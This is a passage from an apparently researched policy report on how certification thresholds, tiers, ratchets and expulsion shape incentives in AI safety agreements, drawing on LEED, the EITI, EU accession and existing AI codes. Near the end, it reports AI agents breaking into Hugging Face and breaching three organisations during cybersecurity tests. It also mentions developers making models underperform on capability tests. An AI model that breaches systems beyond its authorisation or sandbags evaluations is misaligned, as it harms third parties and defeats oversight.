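Sellers also choose a test that is too easy. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one test in five produces no result, sellers will settle on a pass mark of about 0.31, which is also the average quality that buyers expect from a seller that discloses nothing. A pass mark of about 0.57 would be the most informative for buyers, and would reduce the average squared error in their estimates of quality by roughly a quarter compared with the sellers' choice. With the easy test, a product that barely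 passes is no better than the average undisclosed one, yet it gets the same label as the best.

DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could improve outcomes by setting a minimum standard for certificates. When testing is costly, a higher standard also leads fewer sellers to pay for it. A monopoly certifier sets a higher standard than sellers would, but it charges more and tests fewer sellers.

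As an exception, sellers that already have good news about their products may choose harder tests to distinguish themselves. A leading AI company in that position might support an upper tier or start a stricter scheme of its own. DeMarzo and colleagues take quality as given, so their results explain which certificates companies prefer, not how hard companies will work to earn them. Still, companies left to design an AI safety certificate would probably move towards an easy pass-fail standard, so a sponsor that wanted more grades would have to insist on them.

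### LEED buildings gather above each cutoff

LEED, the green-building programme, is a test case for the idea that several thresholds can motivate several groups to improve. It rates buildings at four levels, based on how many points they earn. In one version for new buildings, Certified required at least 26 of 69 possible points, Silver 33, Gold 39 and Platinum 52.

*Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) found that buildings' LEED scores cluster just above each threshold, and *Data Show Plaque Thresholds Push LEED Projects Higher* (Pearson, 2014) reports the same pattern at Silver, Gold and Platinum. Going from 38 points to 39 makes little difference to a building's performance, but it changes the rating from Silver to Gold. If builders had cared only about performance, scores should have been spread smoothly across the cutoffs.

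*Performance or marketing benefits?* distinguishes the savings from a greener building, such as lower running costs, from what its owner gains when others see the certificate. The clusters are evidence of the second kind of benefit. Matisoff and colleagues conclude that this marketing benefit leads builders to upgrade projects that would otherwise have finished just short of the next level. Nonprofits built greener buildings than businesses did and appeared to respond more to the thresholds, so the label seems to matter even to owners who are not trying to maximise profits.

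The two-tier example predicts this for a member close to the next step. Refrigerators clustered at Energy Star's single standard, while LEED's extra levels gave buildings more places to cluster. But each level also gave builders a new place to stop. A project with 40 points already had its Gold certificate and needed 12 more points to reach Platinum, so the scheme gave its builders little reason to earn just one more.

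The clusters don't show how green the buildings would have been under a single standard, which a sponsor would need to know to choose between one tier and four. A builder that needs one more point will also presumably choose the cheapest, which may do little for the environment. An AI agreement that awarded tiers by total points could have the same problem if members could make up for weak security with easy paperwork.

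### A trafficking report with most of its grades below the pass mark

The best-known example involving states is the US State Department's annual *Trafficking in Persons Report*, which grades governments on their efforts against human trafficking. Tier 1 governments meet the minimum standards in a US law passed in 2000. Tier 2 governments fall short but are making significant efforts. Tier 3 governments fall short without making such efforts, and may lose some American aid. Since a 2008 change in the law, a country on the Watch List between Tiers 2 and 3 must drop to Tier 3 after a limited time if it doesn't improve.

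Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report included them, and that countries on the Watch List were also more likely to do so. This fits the idea that a grade has most influence when the next step is close and matters to the government. A country on the Watch List is close to both a better grade and a worse one, and it can pass a criminal law fairly quickly.

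However, the report only partly resembles a tiered agreement. Despite its name, Tier 1 means only that a government meets the minimum standard, and the other tiers describe different ways of falling short. The State Department expects Tier 1 governments to keep improving, but they have no higher tier to aim for. The report is therefore better evidence that grades can bring governments up to a minimum than that they can move them beyond it.

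Countries also cannot resign from the report. A low grade might persuade a state to leave a voluntary agreement, but the United States keeps publishing the grade whatever the state does. The threat to aid adds pressure beyond the grade itself, which makes the effect of the grades harder to isolate. The State Department doesn't assign grades at random, so countries on the Watch List may have faced other pressure to change their laws. And a country can pass a law against trafficking without enforcing it much.

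### From "compliant" to a score out of 100

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) is closer to an AI agreement between states, because countries join voluntarily and can leave. Members agree to publish information about their oil, gas and mining industries, including what companies pay to the government. In the EITI's earlier years, a country started as a candidate and became "compliant", the highest status, once it met all the requirements.

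In 2016, the EITI replaced this with four grades for a country's overall progress: satisfactory, meaningful, inadequate or none. Since 2021, members have received a score out of 100. On each requirement, a country gets 30 points for partly meeting it, 60 for mostly meeting it, 90 for fully meeting it and 100 for exceeding it.

These scores reward partial progress, which the old status ignored, and give some credit for exceeding the standard. But they still mostly reward reaching it, since each step up to full compliance adds 30 points on a requirement and going beyond adds only 10. If each further step is harder than the last, as in the four-member example, a government that cares about its score will usually do better to fix a weak area than to excel in a strong one. That may be sensible for the EITI, where a gap in one part of the record can obscure information in the rest.

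Evidence that the grades changed behaviour is thin. Studies of the EITI as a whole have reached mixed conclusions about its effect on corruption, and they do not isolate the effect of the grades. Doing so would be difficult because the 2016 rules also introduced new disclosure requirements and applied to all members, leaving no obvious comparison group. Higher scores over time would not prove that the grades changed behaviour, because governments may just learn how assessors award points.

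The risk of losing members is easier to see. The EITI's board downgraded Azerbaijan to candidate status in 2015 because of restrictions on civil society groups, then suspended it in March 2017. Azerbaijan withdrew almost immediately. This is only one case, and a strict pass-fail scheme might have lost Azerbaijan sooner. But Azerbaijan could leave and keep selling oil and gas, much as a state with its own supply of chips could leave an AI agreement after receiving an embarrassing grade.

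## What keeps members improving after admission?

The EITI could downgrade Azerbaijan because it kept assessing countries after they joined. If an agreement assesses states or companies only on entry, membership gives them no reason to maintain the practices that got them in, let alone improve on them.

### Benefits granted once

In the one-threshold model, a member receives the benefit only while it meets the threshold. If the sponsor instead handed over the whole benefit on entry and could not take it back, the member with a standalone level of 2 would rise to the threshold of 6 for the inspection, collect its benefit and return to 2. Some of the improvement might last, because a company that has paid for a secure building has little to gain by abandoning it. But it could still save money by dismissing the staff who watch for intruders.

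Several possible rewards in an AI agreement are at least partly one-time benefits. Members keep what they learn from shared research, and a chip keeps working after delivery, although its owner will want newer ones within a few years. Access to a market or to rented computing power is a continuing benefit, because the provider can stop it. A sponsor that wants lasting influence would therefore do better to rent out computing power than to sell chips, if members will accept that.

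A benefit that members must earn again each year only gives them a reason to stay at the threshold. To keep them improving, the agreement also has to raise the threshold.

### After countries joined the European Union

Before the countries of central and eastern Europe could join the EU, they had to reform their courts, civil services and treatment of minorities. Existing members could keep an applicant waiting if it fell short, but lost that leverage once it joined. Under Article 7 of the EU's treaty, they can suspend some of a member's rights, including its vote, for serious breaches of democratic principles. The threat is weak because the other governments must first agree unanimously that a serious breach exists, so two offenders can protect each other.

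New members might therefore undo their reforms. *Why No Backsliding?* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches, 2010) tested this by following 28 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2007. Eight joined the EU in 2004 and two in 2007. The table shows average yearly changes in four World Bank scores, each on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5.

| | EU candidates | New members after joining | Non-candidates, 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
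| Control of corruption | +0.021 | −0.020 | +0.013 |
| Government effectiveness | +0.036 | −0.008 | +0.011 |
| Rule of law | +0.008 | −0.002 | +0.015 |
| Political stability | +0.048 | −0.045 | +0.056 |

Progress stopped after accession, and scores fell slightly. But countries with high scores have less room to rise, and new members also differed from the rest in history, religion and urbanisation. After adjusting for these differences, Levitz and Pop-Eleches found that new members still did better than non-candidates on several measures. On corruption control, candidates had gained 0.122 points a year more than comparable non-candidates, and new members gained 0.086 more. Levitz and Pop-Eleches describe this as "coasting along" rather than backsliding.

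They suggest other forms of influence partly replaced the promise of membership. Countries that received more aid from the European Commission improved faster in government effectiveness, though not in corruption or the rule of law. Countries whose citizens travelled abroad more made faster progress against corruption. In a 2008 survey of 1,200 Bulgarians, those with more experience of the West were less satisfied with their government's efforts against crime and corruption, perhaps because they had come to expect more. Officials also spoke of peer pressure among governments.

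Levitz and Pop-Eleches also consider a simpler explanation, that the EU chose candidates that were already likely to reform. When they allowed for this, the estimated effect of candidacy became much weaker. In the one-threshold model, the candidates' standalone levels may have been close to the threshold all along, which would have given them little reason to drop back after joining.

Later events were less encouraging. *The democratic backsliding paradigm in enlarged European Union countries*, which covers 18 countries, finds democratic decline in Hungary, Poland, Serbia and Turkey, but much less elsewhere. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2020) published research showing that most of the EU's members in the region had lost ground on corruption control since the mid-2000s. Minority protection held up better, because opposition parties that the EU had strengthened kept pressing for it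 after accession.

The earlier study's data end three years after the first eight countries joined, so these findings do not refute it. They do show that a few good years after entry are weak evidence that a reform will last. A new government can have a much lower standalone level than the one that negotiated entry, and only a continuing benefit gives it a reason to stay at the threshold. Lost leverage cannot fully explain the declines, though, because Serbia and Turkey also declined without becoming members.

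Monitoring after entry may help, but the early evidence is unclear. The EU kept Bulgaria and Romania under special supervision when they joined, and their accession treaties allowed it to freeze funds. Levitz and Pop-Eleches found in *Monitoring, Money and Migrants* that reforms slowed in both countries, much as they had in the earlier entrants. This could mean that the supervision added little, or that it stopped two weaker applicants from falling behind stronger ones.

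### Why a fixed threshold weakens

An AI agreement can become less protective even if every member stays at the threshold, because the same safeguards cover less of the risk from a more capable system. For example, a filter that blocks requests for dangerous instructions may be adequate for a model that only answers questions, but it does much less to contain one that can write and run its own software.

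In the earlier example, each point of safety halves the chance of a disaster, so a member at level 6 has about a 1.6% chance of one. Suppose that each year's advance in capability cancels out one point of safety. If the member stays at level 6, the chance rises to 12.5% after three years and 100% after six. The exact numbers are only illustrative, but the risk will rise whenever capability grows and safeguards do not.

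Members may also raise their standalone levels in response to more dangerous systems. If those levels pass 6, the members become safer, but the agreement no longer has any depth. An agreement with a fixed threshold therefore has less effect over time, whether or not its members improve on their own.

### The ratchet effect

Basing a threshold on what members have shown they can do keeps it up to date, but may give them less reason to improve. Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a Soviet factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one in later years, so its manager had less reason to work hard. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) modelled the manager's choice as a trade-off between a larger reward now and harder targets later.

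Suppose an agreement has four members with standalone levels of 3, 4, 4 and 5. The threshold is 6, and all four meet it exactly. Next year's threshold will be the average of their levels this year. A customer offers the leader a contract worth 2 if it reaches 7 this year. Going from 6 to 7 costs the leader another 1.5, so without the averaging rule it would accept and gain 0.5.

With the rule, the extra point raises next year's threshold for everyone by a quarter of a point, to 6.25. Meeting it costs the leader about 0.28 more a year, and the threshold stays at 6.25 if all four members then do exactly what it requires. After two years, the leader has lost more than it gained from the contract. If it expects this, it turns the contract down and stays at 6. Accepting would also cost the other three members about 1.8 more a year in total, so they might well urge the leader to refuse.

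The ratchet effect discourages a leader only if the new threshold would force it to do more than it prefers. In the earlier example, the standalone levels are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the average is 5. The leader is already at 8, so it loses nothing if the threshold rises a little. The ratchet effect therefore discourages members that the threshold has already pushed above their standalone levels, but it may not affect a strong leader unless the agreement bases its threshold on the best performance.

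In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) report an experiment on pay and output in which people held back substantially when good work led to harder terms. The effect nearly disappeared when the experimenters introduced labour market competition. A member of an AI agreement might also hold back less if it could take its record to a rival agreement, but a few states control so much of the chip supply that it may have no other agreement to join.

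*The Ratchet Effect*, a study of annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that firms raised managers' targets after a good year. But managers who had done well tended to find their next targets easier, so the study concludes that they were not penalized for their success. This pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. An agreement could try to copy it by promising to raise the threshold by less than members improve, but members would have to believe the promise.

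### Announcing increases in advance

A schedule fixed in advance removes the ratchet effect, because nothing a member does today changes what it must do later. It also gives members time to prepare, as refrigerator makers did before each Energy Star increase.

Negotiators have to guess how fast the technology will advance when they set the schedule for raising the threshold. If the threshold starts at 6 and rises by one point a year while advances in capability cancel out two points a year, the chance of a disaster still reaches 12.5% after three years. If progress is slower than they expected, members may have to take costly precautions that nobody needs, and some may leave as a result.

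Consultation can also weaken and delay a schedule of rising requirements. Under the EU's Ecodesign scheme for energy-using products, a modest requirement usually takes effect a year after publication and a stricter one two or three years after that. *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS*, which compares Ecodesign with a Japanese scheme, reports that the requirements tended to become weaker and later as officials consulted interested parties. The stricter requirement took effect almost seven years, on average, after the first study began. A schedule that took this long to prepare could be out of date before its first increase.

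Negotiators could link each increase to a capability threshold instead of a date, so that precautions become stricter once a model passes a certain test. This would handle surprises better, but it would give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the test or to avoid testing them.

### Following other members

Another remedy is to base each member's threshold on what the other members do, so that a member's own effort doesn't directly affect its threshold. If four members are at 6 and a leader rises to 7 for one year, the leader's threshold would still be 6 the next year.

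However, the ratchet effect still reaches the leader, only later. The other three members' thresholds rise to 6.33, and once they meet them, the leader's threshold rises to 6.33 too, a year after theirs. If all four continue to do exactly what the rule requires, they end up close to 6.25, the same level as under the simple average. A benchmark drawn from companies or states outside the agreement would avoid this, if there were enough outsiders with similar systems and reliable data about them.

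The rule also has the odd effect of setting lower thresholds for stronger members. With levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the leader would face a threshold of 4, the average of the other three, while the weakest member would face 6. If the members are few and know each other well, they can also all agree to do less.

An ordinary average has its own problem when members are unequal. Starting from the same four levels, it sets the threshold at 5 in the first year, 6 in the second and 6.5 in the third. The weakest member cannot profitably go above about 6.47, so in the third year it leaves and returns to 2. The half-point rise in the threshold therefore reduces total safety from 26 to 23. The leader caused that rise without changing its own level, because its 8 kept pulling the average up.

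### Following the best performer

Since the late 1990s, Japan's Top Runner programme has based energy-efficiency standards on the most efficient product in each category. Every manufacturer has three to ten years to meet the standard, and the programme now covers 32 products, according to Kim (2025) in *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*. Officials can disregard a product that depends on a unique patented technology, and can set the standard above the best product if they expect further progress. The government can name manufacturers that fall short, give them orders and eventually penalise them.

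Products improved more than the government expected. bigEE, an information service on energy efficiency, reports an average gain of 48% across 13 product groups, against a forecast of 35%. Kim reports that televisions improved by 60.6% between 2008 and 2012, against a forecast of 37%, and refrigerators by 43% between 2005 and 2010, against a forecast of 21%.

Products can beat a forecast for reasons other than the standard. Televisions might have become much more efficient anyway as screen technology changed. *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS* also points out that manufacturers may have met the targets easily because the targets were too low.

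The ratchet effect should be strongest under a rule like this, because the best performer alone can decide everyone's future standard. But the leader may also want a strict standard. Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, studied Japanese television makers and identified both motives. A looser standard lets a firm set its products apart from its rivals', while a tighter one may raise those rivals' costs. Which motive is stronger depends on the competition a firm faces, so an AI company far ahead on safety might push the threshold up, while one only just ahead might hold back.

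Japanese rules also let carmakers qualify by adding weight, because heavier cars had lower fuel-economy targets. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found that cars became heavier in response, and an earlier draft of the paper estimated that 10% of Japanese vehicles clustered at the weights where the target became easier. *Unintended Consequences of Japan’s Eco-Car Policies* (Okajima, Okajima and colleagues, 2026) reports that cars with such adjustments increased their relative market share by 31%. An AI agreement with different thresholds for different kinds of model would similarly tempt developers to move a model into the easiest category.

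Two other features of Top Runner would transfer badly to AI. It applies to a manufacturer's average across all the products it sells in a category, so an efficient television can make up for a wasteful one. That works for electricity use, which adds up across products, but a safe AI model does not make up for a dangerous one from the same company. Top Runner is also compulsory for anyone who sells in Japan. In a voluntary agreement, a threshold set at the best member's level could drive out the weakest members, as the threshold of 8 did in the four-member example.

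### Adjustment by majority vote

Members can also keep the power to raise the threshold themselves. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to cut their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals to half of 1986 levels, and let them tighten the limits later without negotiating a new treaty. Under Article 2, countries must try to agree by consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. At first, that majority had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. The London amendment, as published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced that requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

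The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. This is unusual in international law, where a state can generally avoid a stricter rule by not ratifying it.

Members used the procedure quickly. They agreed the first adjustments in June 1990, and these took effect in March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The adjustments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and a further adjustment in 1992 moved the deadline up to 1996 for developed countries. Some later changes were small. In 1995, members lowered one figure in the limit on HCFCs, a family of substitute chemicals, from 3.1 to 2.8, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

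The ozone layer is healing, and the United Nations (2018) expected it to recover by around the middle of this century. The voting rule probably helped, since a country that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out against a compromise. But many of the chemicals also turned out to have affordable substitutes, without which a majority might never have wanted to go further.

The ratchet effect is weaker under this procedure because members base their decisions on scientific and technical assessments instead of a formula that uses each member's performance. Some of the effect remains, because a country that shows it can phase out a chemical cheaply gives the others an argument for a stricter limit.

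The procedure covers only chemicals already on the protocol's lists. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI agreement could have the same gap if its members could vote to make existing tests harder but had to ratify any rule for a new kind of system. A powerful state may also refuse to join if others can outvote it. Requiring separate majorities among states with frontier developers and among the rest might reassure it, but would make stricter tests harder to adopt.

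### How often to inspect

A member has to keep earning its benefit only if somebody checks, whatever the threshold is. Suppose the threshold is 6, the benefit is worth 10 a year, and a member that fails an inspection loses that year's benefit. The member with a standalone level of 2 saves 8 a year by slipping back to that level, so it will comply only if the chance of an inspection is at least 80%. The member with a standalone level of 4 saves only 2, so a 20% chance is enough.

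Longer penalties reduce the number of inspections the agreement needs. If the weakest member would also lose its next five years of membership for failing, a 40% chance of inspection is enough. The reduction is limited because this member gains only 2 a year from belonging, after its costs. The members that most need inspecting therefore lose the least from exclusion.

If a company knows the date of its yearly inspection, it can improve its security just for the inspection, and it can train and release a new model between visits. Unannounced inspections would help with both problems, but states may not allow them at sensitive sites.

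### Is the threat of expulsion believable?

Expulsion is the harshest penalty most agreements have, and it ends the agreement's influence over the expelled member. Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin, in *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*, note that candidates can misrepresent their positions to get in, and that existing members can only partly anticipate how candidates will behave once admitted. Some expulsions would therefore correct mistakes made at admission, but the remaining members might still be worse off.

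Suppose the member with a standalone level of 2 drops from 6 to 5. In the example without advancing capabilities, its yearly chance of causing a disaster rises from 1.6% to about 3%. If the others expel it, it returns to 2 and the chance rises to 25%. The others are therefore safer if they tolerate the breach, and the member knows this. In principle, it can keep lowering its level almost to 2, and the others will still be safer keeping it than expelling it.

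The other members may still expel one that falls short in order to deter the rest, especially if the agreement has many members and several are tempted to do the same. The agreement matters most when its members are a few frontier states or companies, but the threat of expulsion is also least believable then, because each expulsion leaves a large part of the risk outside the agreement.

Expulsion is easier to justify if the benefit of membership is access to advanced chips, because a state that loses that access may also be less able to cause a disaster. This does not apply if the state already has a large stock of chips or can get them elsewhere.

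Partial penalties are more believable because they do less harm to the other members. When the FAA downgrades a country, for example, its airlines lose only the chance to expand. The country still has something to lose and a way to earn back what it lost. An AI agreement could stop deliveries of new chips to a member that failed an inspection but continue to support the chips it already had, provided inspectors could return.

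## What do existing AI agreements require, and do they reward doing more?

The FAA can stop a country's airlines from adding routes until the country meets the standard. No existing AI agreement between states offers a comparable benefit that could be withheld. The closest equivalent is a European Union code for companies, which makes it easier to comply with a law that applies to them anyway.

Of the six instruments in the table, only the Council of Europe convention and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are agreements between states.

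| Instrument | Who may join | What entry requires | What members get | More for doing more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (regional code for companies) | Developers of general-purpose AI models | Documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, risk management | An easier way to show compliance with EU law | Lighter duties for some models |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (company commitments) | AI developers | A published safety framework | Reputation | No |
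| Hiroshima reporting framework (company reports under a G7 process) | Organisations that develop advanced AI | Answers to a questionnaire | Publicity | Only if readers notice better answers |
| White House Accord (company commitments) | Six US companies signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Political goodwill | No |
| Council of Europe convention (treaty) | Its members, states that helped negotiate it, and others by invitation | Measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reputation and a say in how the treaty develops | No |
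| WAICO (organisation of states) | Any state | Acceptance of the founding agreement | Training, joint research and technology cooperation | No |

### An easier way to comply with a law

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet the Act's requirements, but companies may choose another (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

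AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume a company obeys the law if it follows the Code. The benefit under the EU AI Act is slightly weaker. Articles 53 and 55 let companies rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but grant the presumption only to those that follow formal European technical standards. A company that follows neither a code nor the standards has to show the European Commission that its own methods are adequate.

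In the one-threshold model, the membership benefit is therefore only the trouble a company saves by signing. If that is worth 2, a company will go at most two points beyond what it would have done without signing. The law probably has more influence than membership, because fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026. But according to AI Frontiers, fines are unlikely to deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.

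Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to both companies, which helps explain why the consequences of refusing were tolerable.

The safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Before releasing one, a company must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must define in advance which levels of risk it would find unacceptable, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and allow a safety margin for what its tests might miss. It must bring in independent evaluators and report serious incidents within two to 15 days.

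The Code's entry standard is the most demanding in the table, but companies write part of it themselves. Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the Code requires it to proceed only if its models stay within that level. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because a company with a strict limit has more to prove to the regulator than a rival with a loose one, and both get the same recognition.

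The Code also calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so its threshold can rise as methods improve, without a vote or a new treaty. This avoids the problem of a fixed threshold but brings back some of the ratchet effect. Regulators may later expect a company that invents a better but more expensive test to use it on every model. But its rivals would face the same expectation, which might benefit the company if it can run the test more cheaply than they can.

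One provision offers something like a reward by exempting a company from publishing summaries of its safety reports for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". But a model can qualify by being no more dangerous than one already assessed, even if the company has not improved its safeguards. The provision may encourage caution about new capabilities, but it gives companies little reason to spend more on making a powerful model safe.

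The Act, and therefore the Code, also leaves out models that a company uses only for its own research and development. AI Frontiers considers this a crucial gap, because such models are a significant source of the risk of losing control of an AI system. A company that protects its internal models well gets no credit for it under the Code.

### Promises that companies write for themselves

Companies have even more freedom under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 of them made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep the risk from its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

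Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments cannot have caused those frameworks. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the days before the Paris deadline, which suggests that the commitments led some companies without a framework to publish one. The one-threshold model predicts this pattern.

The Hiroshima framework requires less. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has collected reports on how developers apply the code. Companies answer questions on topics such as risk assessment, security and transparency. The OECD publishes the answers without grading them, so in principle a company with poor security could take part by describing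 it honestly.

Unlike a pass-fail certificate, open answers let a leading company describe everything it does above the minimum, and a careful customer can compare its answers with a rival's. This limits pooling only if customers read long questionnaires and believe what companies write about themselves.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest company commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

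Meta and xAI both signed, although neither had accepted the whole EU Code. This fits the idea that an undemanding agreement attracts more members. But the companies also had political reasons to please the White House, so two signatures are weak evidence about how thresholds affect membership.

Because the accord includes most of the leading American developers, it could also reduce the demand for regulation, as happened in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. But it is far from certain that Congress would otherwise have passed something stricter.

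### Shared values or an open door

States have used two main approaches to admission, and neither of them tests how safely a state's developers build AI.

The first is to admit states with similar political values. In May 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a European human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention whose preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share such values. Council members can join the convention, as can the non-members that helped negotiate it, such as the United States and Japan. Any other state needs an invitation and the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

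The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. Signing alone does not bind a state to carry out the convention. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

Even a state that ratifies faces a low threshold for frontier AI. It may either apply the convention's principles to private companies or deal with those companies through "other appropriate measures", and it may exempt activities that protect national security. A state that supervised its frontier developers lightly could probably still comply. Parties may give people more protection than the convention requires, but the convention offers no reward for doing so.

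The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) screens new members in a similar way. It began in 2020 with 15 founding members and partnered with the OECD in 2024. A new country needs the consensus of all existing members, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, and then takes part on an equal footing.

The second approach is to admit any state that wants to join. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that the agreement sets up a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. WAICO's priorities are training and joint research, matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and supporting the United Nations.

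By November, founding membership had risen to 38, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. China was the first to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

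Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI instruments by how they admit members and what they emphasise. They scored each instrument from 0 to 1 on several principles and calculated its orientation as

(sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

The scale runs from −2 to +3. The EU AI Act, which emphasises only rights and safety, scores −2, while WAICO's proposed design scores +2. The four bodies that admit members by shared values, including the Council of Europe convention and GPAI, average −1.25. The four that are open to every state average about +1.1, but this falls to +0.5 without two of them, WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it.

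These scores do not show that open admission leads to weaker safety rules. The formula counts safety as the opposite of development, so an organisation that added a strong safety programme would move down the scale by a point even if it kept all its development work. The scores also measure what founding documents emphasise, not what members have to do. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the documents differently and that they did not test whether independent coders would agree.

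Before the founding agreement, they predicted that WAICO's members would be mostly developing countries, that its founding arrangements would impose no political test, and that its membership would overlap little with GPAI's. Judging by its first signatories, all three predictions look right so far. SESEC lists 37 members, mainly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to GPAI. The Business Times' *Waico* points out that none of the 29 original signatories is a G7 or EU country.

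WAICO could still improve safety, because a country without people who can test AI systems may gain more from training than from a strict entry standard it cannot meet. But the countries with the least capacity need this help most, so a member that improved would, if anything, have a weaker claim to it. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities and questions how WAICO will balance building those capabilities with setting standards.

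China is in WAICO, and the United States is in GPAI and the Council of Europe convention, but none of the three includes both countries. None therefore covers a weakest-link problem that involves developers in both. China has invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, but the Commission's membership would not bring in the United States.

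The same article says the EU had already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative created in late 2025 to secure the supply chains AI depends on. Access to chips is probably the most valuable benefit states could offer in return for safety. But Pax Silica's official purpose is secure supply, and neither WAICO nor the Council of Europe convention gives members more chips for better safety practices.

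### Going beyond the requirements, and turning back

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Competition is the most likely reason, since the exception applies when a rival is close. The original pledge required Anthropic to slow down even if its rivals did not, and no agreement compensated it for falling behind.

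The pledge may not have gone beyond the minimum. Companies had already agreed in the Seoul commitments not to develop a model if they could not keep its risk below limits they set themselves, so Anthropic's change of policy may have taken it from the minimum to below it. But companies can rewrite their limits, and no body has the job of deciding whether a company has broken the Seoul commitments. The EU Code has a similar rule backed by a regulator, so the change of policy did not release Anthropic from that duty for models it sells in Europe.

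In September 2026, Anthropic made a promise that went beyond what the agreements required. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

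The decisions in February and September are less contradictory than they look. A company that admits evaluators gives up some money and secrecy, but does not have to stop work while its rivals continue. OpenAI's promise reduced the disadvantage further. Amodei left the steps that would directly slow development to joint action, as we would expect if his company feared falling behind.

Recent accidents probably made the new promises more attractive. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, describes the attack. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations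 during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These failures were visible and easy to trace, so they gave both companies a private reason to act.

The companies made these pledges 17 days before signing the White House Accord, so it would be wrong to credit the Accord with them. The companies may have known it was coming, but there is no good evidence that it changed their plans. The EU Code more plausibly deserves some of the credit, because it already required independent evaluations of the most capable models, so signatories had to make some arrangements for outside evaluators anyway.

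Embedded evaluators could add the most by examining unreleased models, which the Code does not cover. This would also make it harder to build a secret lead. But so far the pledges only promise future access, and Anthropic's decision in February shows that a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome.

### How far apart are companies with the same label?

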